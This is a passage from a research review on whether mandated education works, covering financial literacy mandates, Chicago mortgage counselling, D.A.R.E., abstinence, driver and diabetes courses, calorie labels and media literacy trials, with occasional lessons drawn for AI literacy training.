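None of the results in the right-hand column differs reliably from zero. In the middle column, the gain in credit scores passes only a lenient statistical test, but the evidence for the other three results is stronger. The 1.9-point gain in financial security is nearly half the size of the loss people report after losing a job. This time, people without any college education benefited too.

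The credit score figures are weaker evidence for standalone courses over embedded lessons than they first appear. The estimate for embedded lessons is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 3 points better, and Collins and Urban acknowledge that it isn't statistically different from the estimate for standalone courses. The last row of the table shows the clearest difference, a gap of 1.8 points that is hard to attribute to chance. But the standalone group has only five states, so an unrelated improvement in one of them could still affect the results.

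A drop of 1.2 percentage points means that, among 1,000 former pupils, 12 fewer would have a subprime score, which makes loans harder to get and more expensive. Collins and Urban give the example of a $300,000 mortgage, on which a subprime borrower could pay over $3,000 a year more than someone with an excellent score. But the courses did not raise the share of people with excellent scores. Most of the 12 probably moved only a little above 600 and would save less than that.

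Embedded lessons have a weak effect partly because fewer than half of schools carry out the mandates to teach them. That alone would roughly halve the effect, but the estimated gain in financial security is only about a seventh as large as with standalone courses, so the lessons may also have been worse where schools did teach them.

This is puzzling because many of the mandates behind the earlier favourable studies were also embedded. Collins and Urban suggest that states designed the content more carefully before 2008. After Utah showed that a full course was possible, states that still chose to embed the lessons may have wanted to require less of their schools.

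### Counselling before a risky mortgage in Chicago

School mandates teach people years before they need the knowledge, but Illinois tried teaching adults just before they took out a mortgage. The state already restricted certain kinds of loan, but lenders had avoided the rules by repackaging their products, so in 2005 the legislature turned to borrowers. From September 2006, many people who wanted a mortgage in ten Chicago ZIP codes had to spend an hour or two with an approved counsellor, who went through the offer and warned them of any problems. The lender had to pay the $300 fee. Borrowers could ignore the advice, but they could not register the mortgage without a certificate showing that they had attended or were exempt.

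In *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling*, Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2014) saw that the rules made it possible to tell whether borrowers learned from counseling or chose loans to avoid it. People with credit scores of 620 or below had to attend counseling whatever loan they chose. People with scores from 621 to 650 had to attend only if they chose certain risky loans, such as those that delay repayment of the sum borrowed, and for people with scores above 650 the list of such loans was shorter. If the advice changed people's minds, the lowest-scoring group should have moved to safer loans, whereas if people mainly wanted to avoid the session, only those who could avoid it by changing loans would switch.

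The results are consistent with borrowers avoiding counselling. Among lenders that stayed in the area, borrowers in the middle group became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to take the loans that triggered counselling for them, compared with similar borrowers elsewhere. The lowest-scoring group, who had to attend whichever loan they chose, did not detectably change the type of loan they took. The final version of the research, *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2020), reports that risky loans fell by 10 to 40 per cent among people who could avoid a session by choosing a safer loan.

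Counsellors saw about 1,200 of the borrowers and told roughly half that they could not afford the loan or could barely afford it. Nine per cent of cases showed signs of fraud. Most people with an adjustable-rate loan did not realise that their payments could change.

The economists also obtained one agency's records of 191 sessions. Borrowers abandoned about a fifth of the offers, more often when the counsellor had called the loan unaffordable or fraudulent, which suggests that some people listened. But about half of the problem loans that went ahead kept exactly their original terms. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from a fixed rate to an adjustable one as the other way round. Across the whole area, the lowest-scoring borrowers took on slightly less debt, by about $1,500 on average.

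The counsellors' information was good, but many people took the loans they were warned about anyway. In *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis*, Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2013) followed 121 of the counselled loans for 18 months. Borrowers were 6.5 percentage points more likely to fall behind on loans that counsellors had flagged than on the others, and the gap was 12.3 points for loans with signs of fraud.

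Even so, the programme reduced harm. Among the borrowers and lenders it targeted, the share of loans in default after 18 months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from a usual level of 27 per cent. All of the measurable improvement came from a change in which lenders operated there. Nearly half of the state-licensed lenders left, more than twice the rate in similar districts, and state-licensed lenders made 61 per cent fewer loans. Lenders had reason to worry, because counsellors recorded their findings in a state database and a clerical error could cost a lender the right to foreclose. Some people who would have repaid probably also lost the chance to borrow, and the economists did not assess whether the area was better off overall.

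Residents and mortgage brokers protested, partly because more than four-fifths of the people in the chosen districts were Hispanic or African American. The state suspended the programme after 20 weeks, and lenders soon came back.

### The case against teaching consumers

Lauren Willis, an American law professor, opposed financial education before most of the trials took place. Willis argues that companies have far more money than teachers and can change their products faster than schools can change a curriculum. A course may also make people more confident without making them more capable, and they may then make worse choices than if they had stayed a little afraid. Willis also argues that education shifts the blame, because a government that has taught people to look after themselves can hold them responsible for a ruinous loan instead of asking why the law let anyone sell it.

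In 2009 Willis wrote that nobody could yet claim that financial education had any effect, and that the barriers to sound research "may be insurmountable". According to a summary of Willis's work by Student Loan Borrower Assistance, a consumer advocacy site, long programmes that teachers tailor to each person are the most likely to succeed, but they cost too much to offer widely. The people who run them also often step in on a client's behalf, so some of the benefit may not come from learning.

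Defenders of financial education can now answer part of this criticism. The barriers to research could be overcome, since Kaiser and colleagues found 76 randomised trials by 2019. They also point out that teaching can be cheap. In a large trial in Peruvian schools, lessons cost $4.80 a pupil, raised financial literacy without harming results in other subjects, and improved the teachers' own credit scores. But they also describe a programme in India that cost $25 a person and brought $39 in benefits, which the researchers still thought too expensive for a large company to offer widely.

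It is harder to tell whether the courses make people overconfident. If they regularly made people reckless, their average effect on behaviour would probably not be positive, but some groups could still do worse even if the average improves. Kaiser and colleagues left out people's ratings of their own knowledge, so we can't tell from their review whether confidence grew faster than skill. Burke and colleagues found that financial security fell among people without college education. This suggests that overconfidence was not the problem for this group, since they seem to have become gloomier about money.

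Trials of courses can't test the argument about blame, because it concerns what governments do. Illinois fits Willis's description fairly well. Its legislature turned to borrowers after lenders had dodged its rules, and the improvement that followed came from lenders. Still, a government can teach people and regulate products at the same time. Despite their doubts, Fernandes and colleagues wanted to keep a narrower role for education alongside regulation and better-designed choices. Familiar examples of such measures are automatic pension enrolment, limits on credit card fees, and rules that make banks refund fraud victims, which put the cost of a mistake on the company. Willis's objection is strongest when a teaching mandate replaces a rule for sellers.

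### What separated the mandates that worked

Officials can check compliance with a standalone school mandate more easily than with one that lets schools embed the lessons in an economics class, because a separate personal finance course has a name, a teacher and a place on each pupil's transcript. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act looks more like the embedded mandates, because an employer may be able to comply by adding an hour on its AI tools to an existing induction. The annual courses that Texas requires of its officials are easier to check, but the gains in American schools came from courses that lasted a full semester.

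More teaching helps, but not in proportion to the added hours. Kaiser and Menkhoff estimate that doubling teaching from four hours a week to eight would raise a typical course's effect on behaviour by about 14 per cent.

Evidence conflicts on whether the timing of financial education matters more than its length. Fernandes and colleagues estimated that one hour of teaching just before people act does as much as 12 hours ten months earlier, and that even 24 hours has no detectable effect after about a year and a half. They therefore recommended "just in time" teaching for particular decisions. But only 29 of their papers gave the delay between teaching and measurement, and Kaiser and colleagues found no clear pattern when they repeated the analysis with more data. In the seven trials that followed people for at least two years, the average effect was still 0.06 standard deviations. Kaiser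 and Menkhoff found larger effects when a course coincided with a relevant decision, but this advantage almost disappeared in randomised trials.

Evidence from the mandates doesn't favour last-minute teaching either. Pupils who took a standalone course at school were still slightly better off in their twenties and early thirties, while Chicago's borrowers got advice when they were about to take out a loan and mostly went ahead with it. One likely reason is that the borrowers had little room to act. Many sessions took place only days before the borrower was due to sign, and some people needed the money urgently for other debts. Anyone who rejected the offer and found a new lender had to go through counselling again. Former pupils, by contrast, have years of ordinary decisions in which to use what they learned. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that future programmes require counselling before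 anyone sets a signing date, while borrowers still have time to bargain or look elsewhere.

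## Does compulsory health and safety education prevent illness and injury?

Researchers can often judge health and safety courses more strictly than financial ones, by counting the crashes or measuring the blood sugar that a course should change. School lessons on drugs, sexual abstinence and driving have done badly on such measures, and the driving lessons may have caused a few extra crashes. Courses for people with diabetes do better, although most patients still have unhealthy blood sugar afterwards. Lessons that teach children to question health claims raise test scores a great deal, but researchers have found no clear change in how the children make decisions.

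### Police officers in the classroom

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) began in Los Angeles in 1983 and became the largest school drug programme in the United States. A police officer normally taught a class once a week for 17 weeks about drugs, alcohol, tobacco and how to resist pressure from friends. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) reports that 26 million American children had taken part by 2007 and cites a cost of at least $100 a pupil.

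Pan and Bai combined 20 studies and found an average effect on drug use of 0.05 standard deviations. Attitudes, self-esteem and resistance to peer pressure improved by 0.10. The 0.05 is probably too high because it is a simple average, so a study with 28 pupils in its comparison group, which found an effect of 0.36, counts as much as one with 2,108, which found 0.01. The nine studies that followed pupils for two years or more average only 0.02. West and O'Neal (2004), in *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited*, gave larger studies more weight and also found an effect of 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

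The longest study began in Lexington, Kentucky, where 23 elementary schools were chosen at random to receive D.A.R.E. and 8 others served as a comparison. Over five years, Clayton, Cattarello and Johnstone (1996), in *Effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (Project DARE)*, found more effect on knowledge, attitudes and social skills than on drug use, and the effects tended to fade. Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999), in *Project DARE*, followed up 1,002 of the pupils at age 20. The two groups differed little in drug use, attitudes or self-esteem, and D.A.R.E. pupils did not do better on any measure. The comparison schools had taught their usual drug lessons, so the study shows that D.A.R.E. added nothing to those lessons, but it can't show whether some drug education is better than none.

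D.A.R.E. has since replaced its curriculum with *keepin' it REAL*, which has ten lessons and more discussion and role play. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, under a contract with D.A.R.E. America. A year after the first survey, 1.8 per cent of pupils said they had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with an expected 9.7 per cent without the lessons.

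The new lessons may be better than the old ones, but this large apparent effect is weak evidence for it. The study compared the pupils with an algorithm's estimate of how much each would have drunk, not with other children. The algorithm used older surveys of how attitudes change with age, and its estimate was already too high before the lessons began, at 2.4 per cent when the true figure was 1.7. Only 24 per cent of the pupils completed a usable follow-up survey, and many had spent part of the year at home because of the pandemic, which probably gave them fewer chances to drink with friends.

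### Abstinence lessons

From 1998 the American government spent $50 million a year on programmes that taught children to abstain from sex outside marriage. States had to add their own money, which brought the annual total to $87.5 million. Congress also paid for a proper test of the programmes, and the federal health department (HHS) published the results in 2007 as *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*.

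Researchers randomly assigned young people in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi to a local abstinence programme or to a group that was not offered it. Attendance was mandatory in three of the four programmes, though in one of these the girls had chosen the class. All four offered more than 50 hours of teaching. Four to six years after joining the study, 2,057 of the young people answered a final survey.

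About half of each group had never had sex. Those who had were 14.9 years old on average the first time, whether or not they had been in a programme, and they reported similar numbers of partners. Unprotected sex was equally common in both groups, although critics had worried that the lessons would discourage condom use. These results rely on teenagers' own reports. If the lessons made some of them reluctant to admit to having sex, the programmes would have looked more effective than they were, but they still showed no effect.

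Pupils in the programmes learned some things that were true and some that were false. Given a list of 13 diseases, they correctly sorted 69 per cent into sexually transmitted or not, compared with 67 per cent for other pupils. They were also more likely to know that birth control pills never prevent HIV (73 per cent against 69). But 21 per cent of them thought that condoms never prevent HIV either, compared with 17 per cent of the others, and 23 per cent thought that condoms never prevent herpes and HPV, compared with 15 per cent. Some pupils seem to have learned that nothing except abstinence prevents infection, which is wrong about condoms. An alarming course on AI could similarly increase under-reliance.

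### Driving lessons and early licences

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) is a review published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. It covers three randomised trials from the early 1980s, with almost 18,000 young people in total. Roberts and Kwan did not count better driving skills as a success, because more skilful teenagers may not crash less.

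| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Crashed, with course | Crashed, without course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 779 male learners aged 17 to 19 | Up to 3 years after getting a licence | 42% | 42% |
| United States | 16,338 high school students | 2 to 4 years after joining the trial | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| New Zealand | 848 students aged 15 to 18 | Up to 18 months after joining the trial | 16% | 14.5% |

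Chance could explain all of these differences. But Roberts and Kwan worried about the last two rows because the courses helped teenagers to get a licence sooner. In New Zealand, boys who took the course had a licence after 111 days on average, compared with 300 days for other boys. For girls, the averages were 105 and 415 days. Teenagers are more likely than any other age group to die or suffer serious injury on the road, so a course that gets them driving earlier has to make them much safer to avoid increasing deaths and serious injuries overall.

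In the American trial, in DeKalb County, Georgia, 87 per cent of the students who had taken a driving course held a licence by the end, against 84 per cent of the rest. Assuming everyone who crashed had a licence, 31.5 per cent of the licensed drivers who had taken a course crashed, against 31.7 per cent of those who had not. The courses apparently made no difference to how safely people drove, but slightly more of the students who took one were driving.

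The New Zealand course may have done better than its row in the table suggests. Its students had many more months on the road, yet only slightly more of them crashed, so they may have been safer for each month they drove. But the number who crashed didn't fall, so the course would not help a government that wants fewer injured teenagers.

Britain's government was planning something much lighter when Roberts and Kwan wrote. Driving examiners were giving 50-minute talks in schools, with no time behind the wheel and a strong emphasis on passing the test, and ministers wanted to reach 750,000 students. Roberts and Kwan thought this might be the worst combination, since it could encourage teenagers to get a licence without teaching them to drive better. They calculated that if the talks raised the number of licensed teenagers by just 2 per cent, 27 more might be killed or seriously injured each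 year. They recommended that schools offer driver education only as part of a randomised trial. (Graduated licences, which restrict when and with whom new drivers can drive, tackle the exposure directly.)

The trials are four decades old, and cars, roads and courses have changed. But the mechanism applies beyond driving, because any course that gives people the confidence or permission to do something risky can lead them to do more of it. An employer who lets staff use an AI tool only after an hour's training should count errors across the whole office, including those made by people who would not otherwise have used the tool.

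### Learning to live with diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes have to manage their own food, exercise and medicine every day. If their blood sugar stays high for years, it damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors monitor blood sugar with a test called HbA1c, which measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells. The result reflects the average level over the previous two or three months, and 6.5 per cent or more usually means diabetes.

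Patients who take a group course do improve on this test. *Group based diabetes self-management education compared to routine treatment* combined trials of such courses. In 13 studies with 1,827 patients, HbA1c after six months was 0.44 percentage points lower among those who had taken a course than among those who had only usual care. After a year, the difference was 0.46 points, in 11 studies with 1,503 patients. A difference of this size would mean a result of about 8 per cent instead of 8.5. The benefit showed no sign of fading in the first year, though only three of the studies, with 397 patients, measured HbA1c after two years.

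Klein, Jackson and colleagues (2013), in *Diabetes Self-Management Education*, were less impressed. They combined randomised trials of 52 programmes with 9,631 participants and found that the courses moved only about 7 more people in every 100 out of the diabetic range. Most participants never reached a healthy level. Few trials followed people for long, and Klein and colleagues thought past trends suggested the gains were hard to keep. They also thought the courses relied too heavily on rules and procedures. For example, a patient who can follow a meal plan at home may not know what to eat at a wedding.

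Both reviews found a real benefit and differ mainly in how large a benefit was expected. A half-point fall in HbA1c is worthwhile for someone with high blood sugar, even if it doesn't bring them back to normal. HbA1c is also a much more direct measure of harm than a quiz score, though it doesn't count cases of eye or kidney damage.

*Evidence-Based Best Practices for Diabetes Education and Self-Care in Appalachia*, a literature review, reports that diabetes education produces the largest improvements in programmes of ten hours or more. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays for ten hours when a patient is diagnosed and two more in each later year. Most employers will probably give a clerk who uses a chatbot much less training than that.

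### Teaching children to question treatments

The Informed Health Choices project teaches a skill closer to AI literacy, how to judge whether a claim is trustworthy. For example, its lessons explain that a friend's recovery after taking a remedy doesn't prove that it works, and that new or expensive treatments aren't necessarily better.

Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues randomly divided 120 primary schools in Uganda into two groups. In one group, children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons with exercise books and a comic-book textbook. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2020) reports how both groups did when they were tested again a year later. Among the children who took the test, 80 per cent of those in the schools with the lessons passed, compared with 51 per cent in the other schools.

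The team then wrote ten shorter lessons for secondary schools and tested them in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 11,344 students. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) reports that 58 per cent of students in schools given the lessons passed a test just afterwards, compared with 26 per cent in the other schools. A year later the figures were 53 and 29 per cent, and the effect on the average score was still about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly three times the average gain in knowledge from financial courses. The gain was largest in Rwanda. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* gives pass rates there after a year of 50.5 per cent with the lessons and 19.5 per cent without them.

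These are excellent results for about seven hours of teaching, but the same team designed the lessons, the test and the trials, so the test matches the lessons closely. In addition, more than a quarter of the secondary students did not take the second test.

Chesire and colleagues also tried to find out what students did with real claims. They asked ten randomly chosen students from each school to recall something they had heard in the past week about the effects of a health action. The students had to identify the claim, say what it was based on, judge how reliable it was and decide whether to follow it.

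About 23 per cent of students who had taken the lessons got every step right, up to and including judging the claim's reliability, compared with 12 per cent of students who had not. The gain was smaller than on the test, but it was measured a year after the lessons ended, on claims from the students' own lives.

Chesire and colleagues found no clear difference between students who took the lessons and those who didn't in the reasons they gave for following or ignoring a claim. The lessons had warned against relying on personal experience alone, yet 84 per cent of the students who took them gave it as a reason, compared with 90 per cent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. These answers suggest that people can learn to recognise weak evidence and still make decisions much as before, though they don't prove that the students chose badly, because personal experience can be a sensible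 part of a decision. Researchers would have missed this if they had only asked the students whether they used the lessons, because 88 per cent said they did.

Unexpectedly, half of the teachers had also seen students rely on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. People who design courses on AI errors might want to consider this before including many convincing false examples.

None of these trials measured whether the students became healthier. Teenagers make few serious medical decisions, so it could take decades to find out.

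### Calories on the menu

Calorie labels inform people without educating them. England and the United States require large restaurant chains to show calories on their menus so that customers see the number when they choose.

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane review, covers 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In 16 randomised studies of what people selected, with 9,850 participants, labels reduced the calories chosen by 1.8 per cent (0.06 standard deviations), or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* compares those 11 calories to two almonds.

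People may also eat less of the food they choose. Eight studies that measured consumption suggest a drop of 35 calories per meal. Clarke and colleagues are confident about the 11-calorie figure but have little confidence in the 35-calorie one, because most of the eight studies were short and took place in laboratories.

At that rate, someone who eats one labelled meal a day would save about 4,000 calories a year, or roughly two days' food, as long as they didn't eat more later to make up for it. This hardly matters for one person, but it might across a whole population, since a label reaches everyone who reads the menu, costs very little and doesn't depend on what anyone remembers from school. Measured in standard deviations, labels change choices about as much as D.A.R.E. changed drug use in the review that found the larger effect, though the outcomes are so different that this is only a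 rough comparison. One expert argued, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that labels would achieve far more alongside policies on prices and portion sizes.

### Why some courses worked

The diabetes courses had several advantages over D.A.R.E. Patients have a strong reason to learn, and on a good course they can practise and get advice on what went wrong. They use the skill at every meal and can see the result within hours on a glucose meter and within months in an HbA1c test. An 11-year-old in D.A.R.E. hadn't asked for the lessons, might not be offered a drug for years, and couldn't tell whether the lessons had prevented an addiction.

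Other research supports the importance of practice. *Effective elements of school health promotion across behavioral domains*, a review of reviews, reports an average effect on smoking of −0.02 standard deviations for programmes without interaction between pupils. The average was 0.29 in the first year for life skills programmes, which train pupils in general skills such as making decisions and handling social pressure. The Informed Health Choices trials are also consistent with this. The primary school children, who had exercise books, did slightly better on the test after a year than just after the lessons, while the secondary students, who had no printed exercises, did slightly worse. But the younger children also had about five more hours of teaching, which could explain the difference just as well.

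School driver education doesn't fit this explanation well. Most teenagers badly want to drive, an instructor corrects their mistakes, and they use the skill constantly once they have a licence. Courses for experienced drivers fit it even less well, because these people already drive regularly and can use what they learn on the way home. Yet Ker, Roberts and colleagues, in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, found no evidence that courses for licensed drivers prevent crashes or injuries. With close to 300,000 participants for some outcomes, they could rule out even a modest benefit.

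So motivation and frequent use are not enough, because drivers rarely see the results of their mistakes. Someone who follows the car in front too closely will nearly always arrive safely, and each safe arrival makes the habit seem harmless. By contrast, a diabetic who misjudges a meal can find out the same afternoon. If this feedback matters most, many AI courses are less likely to work, because a clerk who approves a wrong summary may never learn of the error. Training doctors to use AI may have the same problem when a missed diagnosis takes months to discover. Safety measures such as child-resistant packaging and limits on hot-water temperature avoid this problem because they protect children whatever their parents have learned.

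Education can fail even when its results are visible. In *Effect of diabetes self-management education on glycaemic control*, a randomised trial at a Kenyan clinic, patients had six months of one-to-one teaching. Their HbA1c fell by about 0.4 points more than other patients' did, close to the average for group courses, but with only 96 patients in the analysis the difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been chance. The trial is therefore not strong evidence against the teaching. The same paper cites a review of six studies of individual teaching that also found no significant benefit overall, though patients who started with high blood sugar did improve. Perhaps patients learn something from each other that they don't learn from a nurse, or perhaps only those with the most room for improvement gain much.

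The explanation also comes from comparing a handful of very different programmes after their results were known, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't fix that weakness. Diabetes patients differ from schoolchildren in many ways, and one of the most important is that the patients agreed to take part.

### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tests the effect of a legal requirement to teach health and safety. Researchers compared people who were offered a course with people who weren't, or who had a different one. Economists studying financial education, by contrast, compared states with and without a mandate.

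The abstinence trial comes closest to testing compulsory education, because two of its four programmes were classes that were compulsory for pupils. But the federal government funded such classes without requiring every school to run one. The four programmes were also relatively intensive for the scheme, so an ordinary one would probably have done no better.

The gap matters more for diabetes, because the courses work. Medicare pays for them but doesn't require anyone to attend. Patients who have turned down the offer might benefit the most from a compulsory course, because they never learned the basics, or they might attend and change nothing. Kaiser and Menkhoff found that compulsory financial courses changed behaviour less than voluntary ones. That is a reason to expect a smaller average effect from compulsory diabetes courses, but nobody has measured the difference for blood sugar.

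A mandate might improve the Informed Health Choices lessons. Secondary school teachers often needed far longer than the planned 40 minutes, sometimes up to two hours, and had to fit the lessons around their other work. Teachers, students and officials all said that leaving the subject out of the national curriculum and exams was a major barrier. Making it compulsory would remove that barrier. But it would also bring in schools less keen than the 120 in Uganda, out of 170 invited, that agreed to take part, and governments would have to train many more teachers than the researchers did.

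Calorie labels are already compulsory in some places, but the Cochrane review mostly shows how customers respond to a label, which is only part of what a law might do. Its main search ended in August 2021, eight months before England's rule took effect. A restaurant that has to print calorie counts may also decide to make its portions smaller, and the review did not assess such changes. In Chicago, nearly all of the benefit of compulsory mortgage counselling came from lenders rather than from the borrowers who were counselled. A study of customers alone could miss a similar effect of calorie labelling.

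## Does media literacy teaching protect people from misinformation?

Media literacy teaching usually makes people better at telling true news from false in tests, and one course for teenagers in India still had an effect four months later. It is much less clear whether the teaching changes what people read, share or do, and some of it works partly by making people doubt true news too. New Jersey requires schools to teach media literacy and Finland has long included it in the curriculum, but nobody has credibly measured the effects of either policy.

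Media literacy and AI literacy courses try to teach similar skills. Someone scrolling through news and a clerk reading an AI summary both have to decide whether to believe text that looks convincing. Researchers call the ability to tell true claims from false ones discernment. They usually measure it by asking people to rate a mix of true and false headlines, then comparing the ratings for the true headlines with those for the false ones.

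### Tips, inoculation and lateral reading

The least intensive method is a list of tips. In April 2017 Facebook showed its "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable are probably false. Readers can apply such rules in seconds without looking anything up.

In inoculation, a method named after vaccination, teachers show people a harmless example of a manipulation technique and explain the trick, so that people recognise it later. For example, a cartoon might explain the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Viewers may then spot the flaw in a post claiming that a country must either improve its schools or tackle street crime. This method doesn't require anyone to settle which claims are true, which is useful in politics, where people often dispute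 the facts.

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out who is behind it. Professional fact-checkers do this by opening new tabs instead of studying the page itself. Education Week (2023) gives the example of ILSI, a research group with food industry funding. Its website doesn't mention that Mars, the maker of M&M's, left because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021, but a search elsewhere turns up both facts. Even award-winning academics get taken in by websites outside their own field.

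### What a few minutes can do

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested Facebook's tips in the United States after the 2018 midterm elections and in India around the 2019 general election. They showed the tips to randomly chosen participants and asked everyone to rate the accuracy of published headlines, some from mainstream news organisations and some that fact-checkers had found false. The table gives the share of people who thought each kind accurate.

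| Sample | False headlines, without tips | False headlines, with tips | Mainstream headlines, without tips | Mainstream headlines, with tips | Gap between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, straight after | 32% | 24% | 57% | 55% | 25 points, rising to 31 |
| United States, about three weeks later | 33% | 29% | 59% | 57% | 26 points, rising to 28 |
| India, online | 49% | 44% | 63% | 60% | 14 points, rising to 16 |

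The last column is a simple measure of discernment. Americans gained about six points straight after reading the tips, but only about two points remained three weeks later. The online Indian sample, most of whom had degrees, gained about two points at first, but the gain was no longer detectable after a few weeks.

Guess and colleagues describe the first American gain as a 26.5 per cent improvement in discernment. This sounds larger than it is because it is a percentage of the original gap, which was only about half a point on a four-point scale.

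The tips made no detectable difference among 3,744 people interviewed in person in a largely rural part of northern India. They believed 62 per cent of the false headlines and 72 per cent of the mainstream ones. Only 11 per cent used WhatsApp, the messaging app where many Indian rumours spread, so advice on judging online posts may have meant little to them.

Short videos seem to work about as well as tips. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five 90-second cartoons about manipulation techniques and tested them in six randomised trials with 6,464 Americans. Viewers got better at recognising the technique in a made-up social media post, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but this was the skill the video had just taught. They improved less at telling trustworthy posts from manipulative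 ones, by 0.10 to 0.44. For comparison, Facebook's tips reduced Americans' belief in false headlines by 0.20.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching one, people were about 5 per cent better at identifying the technique in a headline than similar users who hadn't seen it. The gain fell just short of the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter, though each view cost only about five cents. Every headline in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique, so the results can't show whether viewers also began to see manipulation in honest headlines. (One of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns YouTube.)

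### Six lessons in Nebraska

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in a city school district, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The researchers write in Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) that the students, who were in their final year in Lincoln, Nebraska, nearly doubled their scores.

These lessons resemble a mandate more closely than most trials do. They were part of a government course the district already required, so students hadn't volunteered to learn about websites. Schoolteachers, rather than researchers, gave the lessons.

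It is less clear how fair the comparison was. The Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Wineburg is an emeritus professor, calls the study a randomised experiment, while Wineburg and colleagues describe a "matched/control design". If the researchers only matched classes that had the lessons with similar classes that didn't, keener teachers could explain some of the gain. Students who started with very low scores could also have doubled them and still scored low.

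### Two experiments in Bihar

In 2018, villagers in Meerut, in northern India, beat a young man they had mistaken for a kidnapper. WhatsApp messages had shown pictures of dead children, supposedly victims of a kidnapping gang, but the pictures came from a 2013 chemical attack in Syria. A reverse image search, which finds earlier uses of a picture, could have revealed their origin.

Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested whether teaching people to check information would help them identify false stories. During India's 2019 election, fieldworkers visited 1,224 adults in Gaya, a city in Bihar, the country's poorest state. They gave two-thirds of them up to an hour of training at home, in which they taught them to trace images and use a fact-checking website, debunked four political rumours, and left a leaflet of tips. The control group heard about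 plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average than the control group at identifying false stories.

The effect of training differed by party support, which the average did not show. Trained supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, identified 0.14 fewer of the false stories that flattered their party than untrained supporters did, while other people identified 0.28 more with training. Badrinathan suspected that the election had made people more protective of their party, and that the training visit may have made little impression when so many campaigners were also coming to the door.

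In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and two colleagues (2025) later tested a much longer course on teenagers in the same state. They worked with a state agency to offer four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework. The classes covered health rumours, biases, ways to check a source and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. They randomly chose about half of 583 villages for these classes and offered English conversation classes in the others. On average, students attended three of the four classes.

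In the weeks after the last class, discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher in the villages with the misinformation classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the untaught group to above about 60 per cent of it. Six of the eight stories in the test had not come up in class, so students weren't just remembering answers. They also did no better than students in the other villages on questions about the biases they had studied. D.A.R.E., by contrast, affected knowledge more than behaviour.

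The effect was still present four months after the course, when the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students and found gains of 0.26 on health stories and 0.31 on political stories, which the classes had deliberately avoided. Parents of students who took the course were also better at judging health stories, by 0.27, although they had not attended it themselves. The homework and take-home summaries may have started conversations at home.

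It is tempting to conclude that an hour is too short and six hours are enough. But the two studies differed in almost everything else as well:

| | Gaya, 2019 | Villages across Bihar, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with their own phone, internet access and WhatsApp | Teenagers, about one in nine with their own phone |
| Teaching | One home visit | Four group classes with a trained teacher |
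| Subject | Political rumours during an election | Health claims |
| Test | 12 false stories and 2 true ones | 4 false stories and 4 true ones |
| Room to improve | People already identified 9.9 of the 12 false stories | 55% of untaught students believed that exorcism cures snake bites |
| Average effect on discernment or spotting false stories | None detectable | 0.32 standard deviations |

Sample size doesn't explain the contrast. A trial as large as the one in Gaya would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.32, though it could easily have missed one of 0.1. The two studies show that a substantial course can work in a state where a brief one failed, but they don't show that the extra hours were the reason. Among the teenagers, effects appeared only in those who attended at least two classes, or at least three for most outcomes. Amar and colleagues call this analysis biased because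 keener students attend more classes. Assigning some villages to one class and others to four would have tested the effect of dose properly, but they couldn't afford to do it.

Other evidence also suggests that programmes shouldn't be judged by their length. A few minutes with Facebook's tips helped Americans more than an hour of personal training helped adults in Gaya. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), an evidence brief published before the classroom results, concluded that intensive programmes don't necessarily improve discernment more than light ones. It suggested that people also need a reason to use their skills, especially when a false story favours their own side.

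### When doubt spreads to true news

A course can reduce belief in false news without improving discernment. Suppose a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true and 40 of the false. After a course, the reader believes 60 of the true and 30 of the false. Belief in false news has fallen by a quarter, but the reader still believes 30 more true headlines than false ones, because they have become equally harder to convince of both.

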